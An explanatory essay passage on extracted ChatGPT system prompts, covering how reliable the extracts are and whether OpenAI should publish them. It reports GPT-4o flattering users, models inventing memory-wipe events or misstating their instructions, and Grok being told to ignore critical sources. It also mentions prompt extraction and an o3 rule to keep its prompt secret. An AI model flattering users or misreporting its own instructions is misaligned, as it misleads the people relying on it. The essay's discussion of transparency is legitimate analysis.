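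OpenAI can also change instructions quickly, as its Sunday-night repair showed. This is probably why the prompts read like lists of past faults. For example, Zei33's copy of the GPT-4o prompt includes a rule never to use the phrase "say the word", which makes sense only if the model had been overusing it. Such a rule can become unnecessary when the model changes. OpenAI's *Prompt guidance* for the GPT-6.2 models advises developers to reconsider instructions like "be concise", because the new models already write more concisely.

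A model can also change while its instructions stay the same. Someone who had extracted GPT-4o's prompt every day in April 2025 could have found the "vibe" line there before and after the update, and nothing in the prompt to explain why ChatGPT had started praising bad business plans. The goblins are a similar case. Zei33's copies include the text of what is evidently the "Nerdy" personality, an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor", and it doesn't mention creatures.

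An extract also could not have revealed how OpenAI decided to release the flattering model. The company's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, even though its published rules for model behaviour discourage it. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the users' response, which it later called "the wrong call". It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let personality problems block a launch even when the metrics look good.

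## How reliable the extracts are, and whether OpenAI should publish the prompts

All this assumes that the extracts are accurate. OpenAI does not publish ChatGPT's system prompts, so readers can't compare an extract with the original and have to judge its accuracy from other evidence.

### Why a model can misreport its instructions

A model has no special function for displaying its system prompt, so it writes the text out like any other reply. Models are good at copying text from their context, so the result is often accurate, but a model can also skip a passage, add a plausible line that isn't in the prompt, or mix in text from elsewhere in the context. It is also a poor source of information about the product it runs in. Willison (2026), in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, calls it "infuriating how bad LLM tools are at answering questions about themselves", though he isn't surprised,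 because their training data is older than the tools.

Rehberger ran into several such errors when he studied ChatGPT's memory in spring 2025. He noted on Embrace The Red that ChatGPT sometimes printed notes from the profile further down under the heading for saved memories. It also reported three "memory-wipe events" that never happened. His recent chats had discussed memories, and ChatGPT seemed to have inferred that some had once existed. In the same overview, it counted 12 entries under Helpful User Insights, but he found 14 in the section itself.

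A model can also copy a text correctly but be wrong about who wrote it. When Walls extracted the copyright notice that Anthropic sometimes adds to users' messages, Claude Opus 4 attributed it to Walls.

Walls warned that his own chat history might have made his request work, so he doubted it would work for others. He wasn't questioning the output's accuracy, but a history like his could also cause errors. If someone often discusses system prompts, the model has plenty of similar text to mix in, much as Rehberger's chats about memory apparently produced the memory wipes.

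Two extracts can differ even if both are perfect. Rehberger saw only 12 metadata entries in the Mac app instead of the usual 17, free users got a lighter profile, and two copies of o3's prompt dated a day apart have different length settings. A mismatch is therefore weak evidence that either extract is fake, unless both supposedly come from the same model, app, plan and day.

### The argument over the GPT-5 prompt

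Shortly after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, a GitHub user called maoxiaoke posted what was supposedly its ChatGPT prompt. Readers of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, argued about it in a thread that the site frontpage reproduces.

Some readers found the text too short, and one thought that lines such as "Personality: v2" sounded like a computer in a science fiction film. Others pointed out that it had no rules about pornography or contentious politics. The text also forbade GPT-5 to end replies with offers such as "if you want, I can", but several readers said their ChatGPT did this constantly. When one asked about this, GPT-5 recited much of the rule, began another offer and broke off with "okay, I’ll stop before I violate my own rules".

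These objections are fairly weak. OpenAI also enforces safety rules through training and filters, so they don't have to be in the prompt. OpenAI often bans habits that a model already has, so it isn't surprising that the model keeps breaking the ban.

The suspicious "Personality: v2" line also appears in DEJAN's *GPT-5 System Prompt*, which a marketing company posted with the date 7 August 2025, and in Zei33's *ChatGPT 5 System Prompt A*, dated 27 September. Both also have the same ban on song lyrics, but their first lines differ slightly. DEJAN's text could share a source with the disputed one. Zei33's has a later date and a different opening, so it probably comes from a separate extraction.

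Readers also compared the text with GPT-5's behaviour. One reported that GPT-5 refused to give the words of "The Star-Spangled Banner", calling them copyrighted, although they date from 1814. The disputed text would explain this mistake, because its ban on "song lyrics or any other copyrighted material" implies that all lyrics are copyrighted. But another reader got lyrics "all the time", and a third got them by turning on web search. Training could also have caused the refusal.

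A mistake in the text is better evidence. The instructions for making PDFs include a list of fonts for East Asian languages, which labels two Japanese fonts as Korean. When one reader asked a model that identified itself as GPT-4o about these fonts, it also listed those two under Korean. Two models are unlikely to make up the same error independently, so unless the model had found the leaked text online, its instructions probably contained the error too.

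Asking GPT-5 whether the text was genuine was much less useful. One reader got a yes from GPT-5 and a no from the other models. Another asked several times and got "yes", "very close" and "only a portion", though GPT-5 did detect when this reader had altered parts of the text. A third asked whether companies plant fake prompts to fool people. GPT-5 answered yes and gave two technical names for the practice, but someone who searched for them found nothing.

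Repeating the extraction is a better test. A commenter called int_19h argued that a model chooses its words partly at random, so a long text it made up should come out differently each time. If separate conversations produce the same pages word for word, the model is almost certainly copying. Repetition would not expose a decoy that OpenAI had placed in the context, or a passage that the model always leaves out. Nobody in the thread showed that OpenAI uses decoys, and since the copies agree, the disputed prompt was probably largely genuine.

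### How far to trust the profile and the o3 prompt

The evidence for the chat-history profile is strong, because Rehberger and Willison used different requests and got sections that match even in odd details. For example, the obscure model label "gpt4t_1_v4_mm_0116" accounts for 10% of past conversations on Rehberger's test account and 9% on Willison's. On both of Rehberger's accounts, the five newest conversations had more precise times than the older ones. OpenAI has confirmed that the feature exists, but not the wording ChatGPT printed in 2025.

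An accurate copy of the profile can still contain false statements about the user. The introduction to the metadata includes a warning that the data "may be imprecise". Users can check many of the entries themselves, such as their location and occupation.

Rehberger's overview of 30 April 2025, which came three weeks before Walls posted his extract, is the useful early evidence for the o3 prompt. It lists rules on matching the user's tone, rules on browsing, a Yap score and seven tools, including user_info. The copies that other people posted in June have much the same parts. Only one of the June copies has the "oververbosity" line. That line became more credible in August, when the same odd word appeared in Tommy Hughes's GPT-5 extract and Willison found on GitHub that it had leaked from o3 before.

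So the passages that the o3 copies share are probably close to the original, and a line found in only one copy is less certain. But three copies may not be three separate extractions, because people can copy from one another. OpenAI could settle this by confirming the text, but it has only come close to doing so. When it told Willison that the "vibe" line had not caused GPT-4o's flattery, it treated the line as real. It also said that study mode runs on custom instructions, but did not confirm the text that Willison extracted.

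### Why OpenAI guarded o3's prompt

The June copies of o3's prompt include an instruction to keep the exact text secret, though the model may summarise it in a sentence or two. Rehberger found that o3 sometimes refused his questions. This fits Walls's impression that OpenAI protected o3's prompt but not GPT-4o's.

One of Walls's two guesses, preventing misuse, is plausible in itself. He had practical grounds for it, because he takes part in competitions to make models break their rules. But the same concern should have applied to GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model.

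Protecting the model's reasoning explains the difference better, because GPT-4o did not write hidden reasoning before its replies. OpenAI hides o3's reasoning and shows users summaries instead. In the *OpenAI Transparency Report*, for which the research centre Stanford CRFM scored OpenAI's answers about o3, OpenAI wrote that it did not want to make "an unaligned chain of thought directly visible to users". According to Rehberger's overview, o3's prompt names the separate channels for its analysis and its final answer, so it does contain information about how the reasoning is kept separate. OpenAI has not said whether protecting the reasoning was the reason for the secrecy.

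Willison (2025) wrote on 29 July, in *OpenAI: Introducing study mode*, that he was glad OpenAI "mostly" no longer seemed to try to stop people from revealing its prompts. But on 15 August he found GPT-5 "very resistant" to sharing the hidden prompt it receives when programmers use it through the API. OpenAI apparently guarded some prompts and not others.

### Should OpenAI publish the prompts?

People who want the prompts published often argue first that users have a right to know what is steering the model. Willison wrote that he would be much more comfortable with GPT-5's hidden prompt if he knew exactly what was in it. Programmers also have a practical reason, because a hidden instruction may change how their applications behave.

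Prompts also document a company's tools. Willison calls them a "missing manual", because companies have to describe each tool precisely enough for the model to use it. In June 2025 Anthropic let apps built inside Claude send their own requests to Claude. Willison learned how this worked from leaked tool instructions, which included the nickname "Claudeception" and advice on the testing such apps needed.

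Publication would also let outsiders check OpenAI's promises. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI promises never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. Without the messages, outsiders can test ChatGPT's answers but cannot see whether OpenAI has kept this promise. People discovered Grok's instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump, for example, because they could get Grok to show its prompt. Igor Babuschkin of xAI said at the time that the company left its prompts unprotected because "users should be able to see" what it asks Grok to do.

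The main argument against publication is that it could help people misuse the model, as Walls suggested. Secrecy makes misuse a little harder, but DEJAN's copy of the GPT-5 prompt is dated the day the model was released, so a determined person would not have had to wait long for it.

Companies also have commercial reasons to keep prompts secret. Jornal 24 Horas' *Prompt leaking* (2026), an article on a Brazilian news site, reports that many companies treat system prompts as confidential and that leaks can expose intellectual property or passwords. OWASP, a software security foundation, listed such leaks among its ten main risks for generative AI applications in 2025. The risk of exposing passwords is a good reason to leave them out of prompts. The intellectual property concern is more serious for something like study mode, which depends on specially written instructions. But Willison had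 what he believed was the full text of those instructions on the day OpenAI announced study mode, and a competitor could have obtained it too.

Readers can also misunderstand a prompt presented without explanation. In the Hacker News thread, someone took the address "to=bio" to mean a message "for the meatbag", but bio is the memory tool. Others wondered why OpenAI favoured React, a popular toolkit for building web pages, and another reader explained that these instructions were for a feature that displays small web pages inside ChatGPT. This is a reason for OpenAI to publish the prompts with explanations rather than withhold them, since people are already misreading the extracts.

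Published prompts can mislead readers if they are incomplete. After Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, xAI blamed instructions that did not appear in the prompts it had published on GitHub. Willison concluded that xAI should publish each change automatically rather than update the published prompts by hand. On balance, the case for publishing ChatGPT's shared instructions seems stronger than the case against, provided that OpenAI includes the tool instructions and keeps the text current. Each user's profile should be visible only to that user.

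### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclose

Anthropic began publishing the prompts for its Claude apps in August 2024. ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models* suggested that this might force OpenAI to follow, but OpenAI did not. In a November 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* found "no transparency" on system prompts at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and three Chinese companies, and credited only Anthropic and xAI with publishing theirs.

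Anthropic's archive lets people see exactly how its prompts changed between models. In April 2026 Willison used it to compare the prompts for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The prompt for Claude Opus 5, which he quoted in August, describes how US export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models in June. Anthropic explains in the prompt that these events are too recent to be in Claude's training data. But the archive omits tool instructions, so Willison had to rely on leaks for them. As of June 2025, Anthropic had also chosen not to publish the prompts for Claude Code, its coding agent.

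OpenAI does roughly the opposite, publishing the instructions for Codex along with the program's code but not those for ChatGPT. In April 2026 Codex gained a command that keeps it working until it reaches a goal, and Willison could read the two prompts behind it straight away, without wondering whether the model had made them up.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies on whether they disclose the full default prompt for at least one version of their product and explain how they use it. OpenAI's December 2025 entry for o3 reads "Not disclosed" and earned no point. Walls had posted his extract of o3's prompt seven months earlier. The index covers much more than prompts, including training data and computing power. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, OpenAI fell from second place in 2023 to last in 2025, and Anthropic rose from fifth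 to second.

OpenAI did get credit for its Model Spec, a long public document on how its models should behave and whose instructions take priority when instructions conflict. OpenAI argues that it helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". But OpenAI also says the Spec describes the model and not the whole product, which includes memory and other features. The Spec cannot replace the prompts because it does not give the exact wording ChatGPT receives on a particular day.

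In the October 2025 edition of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI promises "further transparency" when it changes a model's behaviour significantly, for instance through system messages, but it does not promise to publish those messages. The instruction to make GPT-4o "a warm and energetic AI friend" seems to be a significant change, but the public knows its wording only from an extract.

European rules may require more disclosure, though not necessarily to the public. The EU's code of practice for AI, which OpenAI has signed, calls for companies to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, including the system prompt.

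In April 2026 Willison described Anthropic as the only major lab that published the prompts for its chat products, apparently leaving out xAI. OpenAI has announced no change for ChatGPT since then. As of late 2026, OpenAI publishes its general rules and its Codex instructions, but people who want to read ChatGPT's system prompt still depend on extracts.
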